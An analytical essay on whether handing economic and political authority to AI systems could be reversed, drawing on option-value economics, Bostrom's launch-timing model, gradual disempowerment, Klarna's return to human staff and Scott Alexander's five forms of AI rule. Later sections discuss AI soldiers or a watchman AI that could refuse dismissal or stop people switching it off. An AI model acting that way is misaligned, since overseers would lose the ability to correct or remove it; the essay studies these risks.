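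Some opportunities also expire. The alignment of the outer planets that let Voyager 2 fly past four of them recurs about once every 175 years. A 1977 ban on launching probes that nobody could bring back would have closed that route for everyone then alive. A moratorium on AI succession could also cause permanent losses. If AI systems would run hospitals better than people do, some patients whom they would have saved will die during the wait. Rival governments that would accept joint terms for a handover this year might refuse them in ten years.

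Arendt rejected abstention as a way out. Philosophers had long advised people to keep mastery over themselves by not acting, but she thought this advice confused freedom with sovereignty, or complete self-sufficiency and control. Nobody can be sovereign, because many people share the earth. A country that refuses to delegate anything to AI still has to live with the effects of other countries' delegation. An agreed moratorium is closer to her remedy for unpredictability, making and keeping promises. She thought promises, like forgiveness, depend on other people, because nobody can feel bound by a promise made only to himself.

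The harder version shows that waiting is not always reversible, but it does not make waiting and acting equal. After ten years of waiting, people can usually still take the step, whereas after an irreversible step they cannot go back to waiting. The exceptions are opportunities that expire and losses to people who die in the meantime. Legislators can look for both by applying the same test to the delay as to the step. Human extinction would end every option, including that of saving later patients, while a delay ends some options for some people. But for an AI system that reads scans in one hospital, with radiologists still on the staff, the delay may well be the less reversible choice.

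The objection therefore works against a treaty that forbids "irreversible" acts without defining the word, since opponents could truthfully call anything irreversible, including the treaty itself. A treaty avoids this problem if it lists what people must be able to get back and requires an assessment of how both acting and waiting would affect those things.

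## When does irreversibility justify extra caution?

Suppose a legislature finds that a step toward AI succession would be irreversible, while a year's delay would not. It still has to decide how much this difference should count. Some people would add an irreversibility premium, meaning extra weight against an action because nobody can undo it. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly with forests and factories in mind. They found that irreversibility justifies extra caution when people can expect to learn something by waiting and don't lose too much by doing so.

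### Learning before committing

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a tract of wild land that somebody wants to develop. People can preserve it now and still develop it later, but they cannot restore the wilderness once they have built on it. Nobody knows yet how much the wilderness will be worth, but people will find out over time. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

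Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result. This is because a planner who has already built a road through a forest can't act on new information, while one who has waited can build if the news is good and leave the forest alone if it is bad.

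Let $b$ be the net benefit of committing, which nobody knows today. If nobody will learn anything, a planner who holds back can expect at most the larger of $\mathbb{E}[b]$ and zero. If the truth comes out before the decision, the planner can expect the average of the larger of $b$ and zero. The difference is what learning adds to the value of holding back:

$$V = \mathbb{E}[\max(b,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[b],0)$$

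Arrow and Fisher called this kind of gain quasi-option value. It is never negative, and it is zero if the sign of $b$ is certain, since no news could then change the decision.

### A worked example

Suppose a government can permanently hand a public function to AI systems. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance of a benefit of 100 and a 40 percent chance of a harm of 100, so committing now is worth 20 on average. Waiting a year means losing 10, but has probability $q$ of revealing whether the handover would help or harm.

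If the truth comes out, the government commits in the good case and declines in the bad one, which is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 on average. If it learns nothing, it commits anyway and expects 20. The value of waiting is therefore

$$60q + 20(1-q) - 10 = 20 + 40q - 10$$

This is more than 20 only if $q$ is above 0.25. With an even chance of learning the truth, waiting is worth 30. With no chance, it is worth 10, and the government loses half of what it could have expected. The step is equally irreversible in both cases. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

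The effect of irreversibility depends on how much it costs to undo the step. Suppose the government can cancel the whole loss by undoing the step at a cost of $K$, and it learns as fast after committing as it would have while waiting. Committing is then worth $20 + 0.4q(100 - K)$, so waiting is better only if $q \times K$ is more than 25. If undoing the step costs 100, it is no better than accepting the loss, and the threshold for $q$ is 0.25 as before. If it costs 50, $q$ has to exceed 0.5. If it costs 25 or less, waiting is never better, however much the government would learn.

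Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business, first in articles such as Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1991) and then in a joint book in 1994. A firm that could build a factory but hasn't yet holds something like a financial option, which is a right, but not a duty, to buy at a set price. Building the factory uses up the option, so the firm should build only when the expected return covers the value of the option as well as the cost of the factory.

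The two literatures developed separately. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) examines how their option values are related. In the example, learning is worth $40q$, but the right to wait adds only $40q - 10$ to the value of committing now, because waiting a year loses 10. If $40q$ is less than 10, the right to wait adds nothing.

### The case against a separate premium

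A government that has done this calculation shouldn't then add a penalty for irreversibility, because the value of waiting already includes everything the government gains by keeping its choice open. Suppose $q$ is 0.2, so that waiting is worth 18 and committing is worth 20. An official who subtracts 5 from the value of committing "because we can't undo it" would make the government wait and lose 2 on average.

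It is also easy to count the same discovery twice by adding option value to the value of information. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes the two. If $q$ is 1, the option value is 40, the amount by which learning raises the value of holding back. The value of information in the decision as a whole is only 30, because the government would have committed at once without learning, and learning raises the value of its best choice from 20 to 50.

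A premium makes more sense as a substitute for a calculation that nobody has done. Henry's result suggests that officials who look only at averages will make too many irreversible decisions, and few governments estimate their chance of learning something before they delegate a function. A rough premium might bring them closer to the right answer, but it should be large when they expect to learn a lot and zero when they expect to learn nothing. A fixed penalty for irreversible acts would not vary in this way.

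Expecting to learn more does not always justify more caution. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein gave a condition under which people who expect to learn more should keep more options open, and showed that without such a condition they sometimes should not. Suppose one of a country's two AI-run power grids will fail next winter, with each equally likely to fail. The government has two emergency crews that can each run a grid by hand, and it must station them before winter. A failure with no crew in place costs 100, and permanently disbanding a crew saves 10. If nobody can find out which grid will fail, disbanding one crew saves 10 but costs 50 on average, so the government should keep both. If engineers will know by autumn, one crew is enough, so the government should take the irreversible step of disbanding the other.

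Here information is worth 50 to a government with one crew and nothing to a government with two. That fits the finding in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* that the prospect of learning favours caution if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. The paper also finds that this effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, so examples like the two crews show that the effect has to be checked in each case, not that learning usually favours irreversible steps.

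Another difficulty, which Pindyck raised in his work on environmental policy, is that precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD's guidance on cost–benefit analysis makes the same point with the example of fishing boats that nobody can convert to another use. Suppose a government could spend 30, which it could never recover, on a reserve of trained clerks in case an AI system fails. The chance of failure is 40 percent, and the loss would be 100 without the reserve, so spending 30 now is better than risking an average loss of 40. But if the government can wait a year to find out whether the system is failing, it will lose 20 in that year if it is, and only then need to pay for the reserve. The expected cost of waiting is 0.4 × (20 + 30) = 20, so the government should delay the precaution.

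The argument for delaying a precaution because its costs cannot be recovered applies to precautions that need heavy spending at the start, such as an international inspectorate or a duplicate workforce. It is weaker against a simple ban, which a legislature can lift without losing much past spending. It also assumes that the government can still train clerks a year later. If the last people able to teach them are about to retire, option value favours paying for the duplicate workforce now.

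### Whether waiting would teach anything about successors

The most serious objection to a premium in the case of AI succession is that $q$ might be close to zero. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whatever people decide about the land. That is reasonable for a forest, because people will learn how much they want forests over the next few decades.

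Engineers can find out in a few years whether an AI system follows instructions under pressure, or whether a ministry can still work without it. But Kulveit's main reason for waiting was that nobody understands consciousness or value well enough to judge whether AI successors would have either. Philosophers have argued about both for centuries, and more time might produce more arguments rather than an answer.

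In the example, suppose that each year of waiting lowers the government's result by 10 and has a chance $h$ of revealing the truth. A government that waits until it learns the truth will wait $1/h$ years on average, so its expected result is $60 - 10/h$. This is better than committing now only if $h$ is above 0.25. If $h$ is 1 percent, the government loses 1,000 on average by waiting, in order to gain 40 from knowing the truth. A reflection lasting thousands of years could still be worthwhile, but only if the loss from each year of waiting were very small compared with what was at stake.

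People may also learn only by trying. Suppose that waiting alone reveals nothing, but that handing over a tenth of the function for a year reveals the truth half the time. The trial is worth 2 on average, and delaying the other nine-tenths loses 9. After the trial, the government commits the rest if the news was good or if it learned nothing, which is worth 36 on average. The total is 29, compared with 20 for committing everything now and 10 for waiting idly. Hanemann noted in 1989 that some results about option value change when people can develop land in part, and partial steps matter even more when people learn from the steps themselves. But a trial's consequences have to be small as well as its size. Irreversibly handing over a tenth of an army might be enough to stop anyone from taking the rest back.

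A moratorium on full handovers could defeat its own purpose if it also banned small experiments. If it allowed them, it would have to specify how the experimenters would stop.

### What delay costs

In the example, the loss from a year's delay is a tenth as large as the harm the government fears. Real estimates of the loss from delay differ by many orders of magnitude, mostly because people disagree about whose lives to count.

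In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each one, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost with every second of delay. Bostrom concluded that even someone who wants to maximise the number of good lives should put caution ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing the risk of never settling space by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

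During a delay, the expansion of the universe also puts galaxies permanently out of reach. Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that this reduces what humanity could reach by about one part in five billion each year. At that rate, the ten-thousand-year reflection MacAskill imagined would put two millionths of the total out of reach. It would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of losing everything by more than two in a million.

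This calculation assumes that waiting is safe. If the yearly risk of extinction from wars, engineered diseases and so on were still one in 100,000, the risk over ten thousand years would be nearly 10 percent. That risk far outweighs the lost galaxies, which is why Ord puts existential security before the long reflection. Anyone weighing a moratorium on succession that began before existential security was achieved would have to count those dangers against it, along with the loss of any protection from them that AI systems could have provided.

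People who care mainly about those alive today reach very different answers. Bostrom said in 2003 that someone with this "person-affecting" view would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of people dying of old age first. He does this calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability $x$ of killing everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as $(1-x) \times 1400$ is more than 40, which holds for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

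He then asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk over time. Let $p_0$ be the risk of catastrophe today, $r$ the rate at which it falls, $m_0$ the present death rate of 1/40 a year and $m_1$ the later rate of 1/1400. The best launch date is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or today, if the expression in brackets is 1 or less. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists results that include these:

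| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

As in the government's case, postponing a launch is pointless if nothing improves in the meantime. The choice is then between launching now and never launching. If people value each later year 3 percent less than the one before, and the risk is 50 percent and will never fall, the best choice is never to launch.

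Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest just after the dangerous system exists, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, including gradually becoming a permanent ban. If the people in charge are always healthy and have decades left to live, each new group may have good reason to postpone the launch again. Hanson has the same worry about the long reflection, but this mechanism doesn't require anyone's values to change.

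In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and mostly considers their well-being rather than what they want. He expects that most people would not accept a 95 percent risk, or even a 1 percent risk, of everyone dying in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

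Readers of the forum version made similar objections. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a small chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view the whole truth and was working out what follows from one part of a more plausible position. The paper says its analysis doesn't imply any particular policy.

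Bostrom's arithmetic is correct given his assumptions, but it supports much less than the 97 percent figure suggests. He notes that the risk can also stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96 of every 100 people would count as an improvement, because 4 percent of 1,400 years is 56 years, which is more than 40. Few people would accept such a launch, and most who refused would not be making a mistake about averages.

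Bostrom's argument is strongest against a halt to all advanced AI, since that would delay medical advances. Deaths from disease are a weaker reason for permanently handing over a parliament or an army to AI. Bostrom says that if specialised AI or ordinary research produced effective anti-ageing treatments, it could make sense to wait much longer, perhaps 50 years. The harm from a moratorium on succession therefore depends heavily on whether it allows medical research to continue.

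### Sunstein's precautionary principle

Sunstein has proposed a legal rule based on option value, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this rule, when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about how likely or how large it is, they should be willing to pay for the option of preventing it later. He offers this in place of stronger precautionary principles, which forbid any act that might do serious harm. He thinks those principles forbid everything, since precautions might do serious harm too.

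His version limits how much regulators should give up for a delay. In the government's case, with an even chance of learning the truth, keeping the option open for a year is worth 20, so regulators should accept the delay only if they lose no more than 20 by waiting.

A practical objection is that regulators who don't know how likely the harm is can't calculate what the option is worth. If they think $q$ could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the option could be worth between 4 and 36, and both sides of a dispute could cite the principle. This is a weakness, but some answers are still clearly wrong. For example, a delay costing 50 would not be worthwhile even if the government were certain to learn the truth.

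Delay can also cause irreversible harm, so we cannot use the principle to decide which option to keep open without estimating the losses from both acting and delaying.

It also doesn't cover every good reason for refusing a step. If the government in the example thought the bad outcome had a 60 percent chance, committing would be worth −20, and the government should refuse even if it would never learn more. Sunstein has a separate principle for catastrophes, which rests partly on the size of the possible loss. Human extinction would be both irreversible and catastrophic, so people who oppose risking it don't need to show that waiting would teach them anything.

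The reasons for a moratorium therefore affect how long it should last. If legislators adopt one because they expect to learn more, they should fund the research they are waiting for and review the moratorium if the research stalls. If they adopt one because the risk is too high or because most people have not consented, it should last until the risk falls or people agree, regardless of what anyone has learned about the nature of the successors.

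## When does economic delegation to AI become hard to undo?

A firm that replaces its bookkeepers with an AI system can usually hire again, but if every firm does the same, the economy may be unable to go back. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the fullest case for this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

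### Why institutions serve people

People deliberately steer economies and governments by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions serve people mainly because they need people in order to work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and workers' pay has made up about 60 percent for more than a century. Companies therefore have to make things people want and pay people to make them. Governments, even dictatorships, need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and the police.

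AI could weaken this need one job at a time. A firm that hands work to AI cuts its costs, and its competitors have to follow or lose customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to keep getting cheaper than staff, because a supplier can copy an AI system for the price of the computers it runs on, while a person needs years of training. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, and few similar requirements apply to AI. Earlier machines replaced people too, but a calculator only did the arithmetic, while AI may also decide what to calculate. Workers who lose their wages have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those workers want.

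Something similar happens to governments. Suppose that 80 of every 100 euros a government collects come from people's work. If bad schools make workers a tenth less productive, the government loses 8 euros. If AI profits later supply most of the revenue and only 10 euros come from work, the same drop in productivity loses it 1 euro. Officials who care only about revenue would then have far less reason to fix the schools. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income and so depend less on their citizens. They expect governments to depend less on people in armies, police forces and courts too.

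These changes can reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can use some of the profit to lobby against limits on it. A government could tax AI companies and support everyone who has lost a job, but those citizens would then depend on the government more than it depended on them.

People might not notice any of this in time. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over the early tasks and collapse shortly before it takes over the last ones. A legislature that waited for wages to fall would act only after most of the automation had happened. People might even stay rich the whole time, from shares or state payments, while AI systems made more and more of the decisions about what the economy produced.

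### Where the point of no return lies

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible" and warn that people may end up unable to recover. They explain why going back would be hard, but don't estimate how long it would take or when it would stop being possible. They mention thresholds and tipping points only in their list of questions for future research. This matters for a moratorium because a government that no longer needs its workers has lost a reason to serve them, but not necessarily the ability.

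*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control is not enough. By this standard, an economy in which AI did nearly all the work could still be reversible if voters could order a change and enough people could carry it out.

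*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model with a threshold of AI ability beyond which people's dependence on AI becomes irreversible. But the evidence so far supports only the model's assumed rates of skill decay. The paper treats the threshold as a hypothesis and suggests ways to test it, for example by taking AI away and checking whether people regain their abilities along a different path from the one by which they lost them. Until someone runs such a test over several years, legislators can't use the threshold to set a limit.

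### How early choices become fixed

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur explained how a market can get stuck with a technology that has increasing returns, meaning that it becomes more attractive to the next user as more people adopt it. AI bookkeeping plausibly works this way, since suppliers learn from each customer and other software makers design their products to work with it. Human bookkeeping does too, because a country with many bookkeepers also has colleges and agencies that supply more of them.

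Suppose that firms choose one after another, in random order, between an AI service and human bookkeepers. Before any firm has chosen, half of them prefer AI by €40,000 a year and half prefer people by the same amount. Every firm that chooses an option makes it worth €10,000 a year more to each later firm. At first, each firm follows its own preference. But once AI is five firms ahead, its lead is worth €50,000 a year, so every later firm chooses AI, even those that initially preferred people. The same would happen with human bookkeepers if they got five firms ahead first.

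Each option has an even chance at the start, and one of them wins after 25 firms on average. If the first three firms happen to prefer AI, AI's chance of winning rises to 80 percent. When AI is five firms ahead, the next firm that prefers human workers would need a subsidy of just over €10,000 a year to hire them. When AI is 25 firms ahead, it would need more than €210,000 a year. Arthur also gave an example in which everyone chooses what pays best at the time, yet they all end up with a technology that pays less than the alternative would have by then.

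Markets don't always lock in to one option. If other firms' choices could never add more than €30,000 to an option's value, each firm would keep following its own preference and both options would survive. Firms in Arthur's model also never reconsider their choices, whereas real firms do.

A related process could happen inside a single organisation. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) models a setting where tasks go to whichever system is most useful, and a system becomes more useful as it does more tasks. A system that stays ahead for long enough takes a growing share of the work, and people may keep their posts without making the decisions that matter. This follows from the assumption that use makes a system more useful, which is plausible for an AI system that has handled a firm's correspondence for years, but the size of the effect would have to be measured.

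The human option can also get worse before AI has replaced anyone. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people who expect AI to take a job have less reason to train for it, and firms have less reason to train them. If enough students avoid bookkeeping, firms will eventually have to use AI because they can't find bookkeepers. A moratorium would have trouble preventing this, since firms would not have done anything that the moratorium could forbid.

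### Would people stop it?

The sociological objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes things worse and describe a society sliding toward disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects political movements, countermovements and large differences between countries, so the process might split into several paths or reverse. The English monarchy's loss of power gives this view some support, because its early stages included a civil war and a revolution.

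Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that pressures in one area spread to others, so people who try to protect their jobs through politics find that companies are using their new wealth to influence politics too. This is a reason to expect opposition to fail, but it doesn't show that there would be little of it. Jedlička includes lock-in among the social processes he expects, so he hasn't shown that opposition would come before people had lost the means to go back.

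Other critics argue that people would still own the AI companies and receive their profits, so AI might concentrate power in a few owners but wouldn't disempower everyone. The usual reply is that ownership gives people control only while somebody enforces it. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how the government spends it. Even if the critics are right, most people would be unable to reverse the change, and the owners, who could, would have the least reason to.

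Commenting on a forum version of the paper posted by Kulveit, Matthew Barnett asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good. He noted that aristocrats lost influence because of the industrial revolution, and most people don't think that was bad. Kulveit's coauthor David Duvenaud uses the same example as a warning in an interview published by Wilbin. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth.

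The example supports Duvenaud on reversibility, because the aristocrats never regained their position. It supports Barnett's view that the loss could be good, but only if AI systems would be as worthy of power as the people who gained from the aristocrats' decline, which nobody yet knows.

### A firm that went back

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known case of a firm reversing an automation. In 2024 it put AI in charge of much of its customer service and claimed that the system did the work of 700 full-time agents. Fortune (2025) reported in May that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was hiring people again because the AI approach had led to "lower quality", and that he wanted customers always to be able to reach a person. According to FinTech Weekly's *Klarna Reverses Course on AI Customer Support, Resumes Human Hiring*, the company had paused hiring for a year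 and was now seeking remote workers among students, people in rural areas and loyal Klarna users.

Klarna's return to human customer service was harder than its move to AI. Futurism reported that Klarna moved software engineers and marketers into customer service to fill the gaps, so it also lost the work they would otherwise have done. The reversal was only partial. Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* quotes a company statement describing a mixture of AI and human support that was "not a step back from automation".

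When Klarna went back to human customer service agents, it had advantages that a whole economy might lack. It went back within about a year, while other companies still employed agents and many people knew how to do the job. If every company had automated customer service ten years earlier, Klarna would have had far fewer experienced people to hire. Its chief executive also wanted to go back, and he had a commercial reason because the AI service was worse. He would not have had that reason if the AI service had been better.

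Most figures on delegation to AI show how much people have delegated, but not whether they could take the work back. A survey of AI use, for example, would have counted Klarna as a user both before and after it changed its mind. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of GDP that AI produces, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision, but these measures would have the same limitation.

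Suppose that AI writes 90 percent of the code at two software companies, each with 100 engineers. At one company, the engineers check every change and could have written it themselves. At the other, nobody has read most of the code. Both companies would report the same share of AI-written code, but the first could resume writing the code themselves within days, while the second might need years to understand its own product.

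Even the careful company would have trouble replacing its AI system's output. Without the system, its engineers would produce a tenth of what the company produces now if they kept writing code at their present speed, and perhaps two or three tenths if they no longer had to check the system's work. The company could return to the smaller amount of software it made before AI, but it would need several times as many engineers to match its present output. By then, its customers might depend on the larger amount. An inspector would therefore have to ask whether people could resume the work at the scale others had come to rely on.

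### The cost of going back alone

In a Harvard lecture that he published in Hyperdimensional in the autumn of 2026, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, imagined a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and manufacture its goods better than competitors whose staff use AI as a tool. If people only slow the company down, its managers and owners have a powerful incentive "to take their hands off the wheel". People could end up without real authority over the economy even if each decision to delegate is sensible and no AI system rebels.

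Ball rejects this outcome. He thinks people should stay in charge because they built civilisation and have a right to direct their own lives, whether or not machines have better judgement. But someone would have to pay for keeping people in charge when machines are more efficient, and competition makes this very expensive for any one firm.

Suppose ten firms sell the same product, which costs €100 to make with AI and €110 with people. If one firm goes back to using people, it has to charge €10 more than its competitors, so it will probably lose most of its customers and might go out of business. If all ten go back, the price rises by about 10 percent and each firm can keep most of its customers. When legislators limit how much a step like this may cost to reverse, they should use the lower, industry-wide cost only if somebody has the power to make all the firms go back together.

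A national government has that power over firms that compete only with one another, but not over foreign competitors. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and the one that keeps people in charge grows by 2 percent a year while the other grows by 5 percent. After twenty years, the second economy will be about 1.8 times the size of the first. The first country would still be richer than when it started, but it would have less influence over trade and might have trouble defending itself.

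Competition doesn't always stop companies from reversing delegation to AI. Klarna, for example, went back partly to keep its customers happy. Competition becomes an obstacle when AI does the work better or more cheaply, which is also when people are most likely to delegate nearly everything.

### Paying for a way back

Firms can make delegation easier to reverse by preparing beforehand. Suppose a firm needs 100 clerks, at €50,000 a year each, to do its accounts by hand, and an AI service would do the work for €1 million a year. The firm could dismiss all the clerks and let the supplier keep the records in its own format, under a contract that the supplier may end at any time. This would save €4 million a year, but the firm could return to manual accounting only by finding 100 clerks and reconstructing its records.

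Alternatively, it could keep some clerks and have them do part of the accounts by hand. Its contract could oblige the supplier to hand over the records in a usable form and to continue the service at the agreed price for a notice period while the firm rebuilt its team. If each clerk can train two more in six months, and the new clerks can then train others, the team triples every six months. The number of clerks the firm has to keep depends on how much notice the contract guarantees:

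| Notice period | Clerks to keep | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | €5 million |
| 6 months | 34 | €1.7 million |
| 12 months | 12 | €0.6 million |
| 18 months | 4 | €0.2 million |

With a year's notice, the firm keeps €3.4 million of the €4 million saving. A longer notice period is cheaper still, but a team of four could disappear after a few resignations. The contract also doesn't protect the firm if the supplier goes bankrupt or if the AI system is dangerous and must be shut down at once. A firm whose work can't stop for a year, such as a power grid operator, would need many more people on hand.

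Workers also have to stay in practice if delegation is to remain reversible. *The enrichment paradox* finds that a perfectly reliable AI system leaves people most vulnerable in the long run, presumably because they never have to do without it. It recommends "fire drills" in which people do the work themselves, and cites American aviation regulators' recommendation that pilots fly by hand more often.

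But a firm that pays €0.6 million a year for clerks has higher costs than a competitor with none, so it will be tempted to dismiss them in a bad year. A law could remove this disadvantage by requiring every firm to stay able to reverse its delegation to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to look for ways around any rule that costs them a lot of profit, and they regard most limits on AI's influence as stopgaps.

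Governments may also become less willing to pass such laws. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for taxing AI by the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, it processes, and for passing the tax before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The paper relies on the comparison with oil states but overstates it, claiming that most citizens of countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oil governments can treat their citizens generously without giving them much say. The argument about timing doesn't depend on that claim, because while taxes on wages still fund most of the budget, workers can threaten to withhold something the government needs.

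A government could also use a tax on AI to pay for the clerks. If its trading partners refused to adopt the same rule, exporters that paid for their own clerks would have to compete with foreign firms that keep no clerks. Paying for the clerks would cost the government €0.6 million a year for each firm like the one in the example.

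## Could political authority be handed to AI and taken back?

A government has the power to order firms to keep trained clerks. But if it gives its own authority to AI systems, no higher body can make it preserve a way to take that authority back. People who later want the authority returned will have to rely on whatever means they still have.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, people in control can change their goals, notice what is happening, intervene, and deal with whatever gets in the way. They work through organisations whose goals roughly match their own. A constitutional clause that lets voters dismiss an AI government gives them very little of this control. Voters also have to know what the government is doing, and they need officials, workers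 and soldiers who will carry out the dismissal if the government resists.

### Five forms of AI rule

In an October 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defended handing political authority to AI by describing five forms of AI rule, from weakest to strongest. He sees the state as a service provider, so he thinks people should be as willing to automate lawmaking as rubbish collection if machines do it better.

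Alexander calls the weakest form of handover Kemalist AI, after the Turkish generals who saw themselves as guardians of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and removed elected governments that they thought threatened it. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he worries about rulers who no longer need workers or soldiers. Whoever commanded AI systems that did both jobs could take power permanently, without help from anyone who believed in democracy. If the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve every military order, they could still take power together. Alexander would therefore make AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person or group. He accepts that this is already a handover, much like the trust people now place in human soldiers, "just more final".

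A legislature could end the arrangement by voting to disband the AI soldiers, and soldiers loyal to democracy should obey. But the soldiers would decide for themselves whether the vote was genuine. If they decided it wasn't, the legislature would have no other army to enforce it, and a general strike would achieve little in an economy that AI systems ran. Voters might understand what was happening and be unable to stop it. A human army also changes as officers retire and recruits bring in the opinions of the society they grew up in, whereas AI soldiers might keep the same idea of democracy for centuries.

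In the form Alexander calls President Claude, after Anthropic's AI model, a constitutional amendment lets an AI system run for president. He asks readers to imagine a candidate that can't lie, wants nothing for itself and has policies closer to theirs than any human candidate's. Voters could remove this president at the next election, so the office is easier to take back than command of the AI soldiers, although Alexander ranks the presidency as the stronger form. But AI soldiers would still have to enforce the election result, and voters would need trustworthy information. Alexander argues for an AI president partly because AI-optimised propaganda could let psychopaths win elections, but such propaganda could also keep a bad AI president in office.

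In the Parliament of Angels, each citizen trains an AI representative, for example by writing essays or answering a questionnaire. The representative then negotiates and votes as the citizen would with more knowledge and time. Citizens can override their representatives and vote directly, so in principle this is the easiest form to take back. But citizens would delegate because they didn't have time to study the bills. If 5 percent of citizens read a bill and all of them vote no where their representatives would have voted yes, a bill that would have passed by 60 to 40 still passes by 55 to 45. If the representatives had stopped reflecting what citizens wanted, restoring an elected parliament might require half the country to override them on the same vote.

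The next form Parekh (2026) lists in *AI* is the Night Watchman. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. An AI system in that role would leave nearly everything else to people, who could go on electing governments and running ministries, and so would keep much more practice at governing than they would under an AI president. But they probably couldn't dismiss the watchman, because a system able to stop any armed group could also stop people from switching it off.

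Alexander calls the strongest form "God". Once people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, meaning that it reliably wanted what was good for them, they would ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. Teslo reads him as favouring this form. Only the AI could then give power back, and people could only ask it to. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, written partly against Alexander, Zhou (2026) states for the record that he does not consent. He suggests that if enough people write down what they want, the AI may remember their words and return control. A benevolent AI might well do so, but people would be depending on its character.

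### Who may dismiss the guardian?

Alexander wants AI soldiers to serve as a guardian that can stop any group from seizing power, but this creates a dilemma. If a group can dismiss the guardian, that group can do so and then seize power. If no group can dismiss it, people can't correct a mistake in how they built it.

A constitution can adjust which groups the guardian restrains by changing the share of voters needed to dismiss it. If dismissal takes 60 percent, the guardian can stop a president with 55 percent support from cancelling elections, but not one with 65 percent. If the guardian goes wrong and only 55 percent of voters want to dismiss it, they can't. Raising the threshold to 75 percent would protect democracy from more popular tyrants and make a faulty guardian harder to remove. A threshold can stop a tyrant and still let voters remove a faulty guardian only if more people would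 vote against the guardian than would support the tyrant.

Requiring two votes four years apart to remove the guardian would stop a president from using a moment of panic to do so, but it would also give a faulty guardian four years' warning. With or without this requirement, a vote to remove the guardian works only if the guardian obeys it.

The case for a permanent guardian is strongest if a human dictatorship would be permanent too. Alexander points out that the defenders of freedom have to win every time, because a would-be dictator has to win only once. Suppose the risk of a permanent human takeover is 1 percent a year, and a permanent guardian has a 20 percent chance of being disastrously flawed. The cumulative risk of a takeover reaches 20 percent after about 22 years and 63 percent after a century, so the guardian looks safer in the long run.

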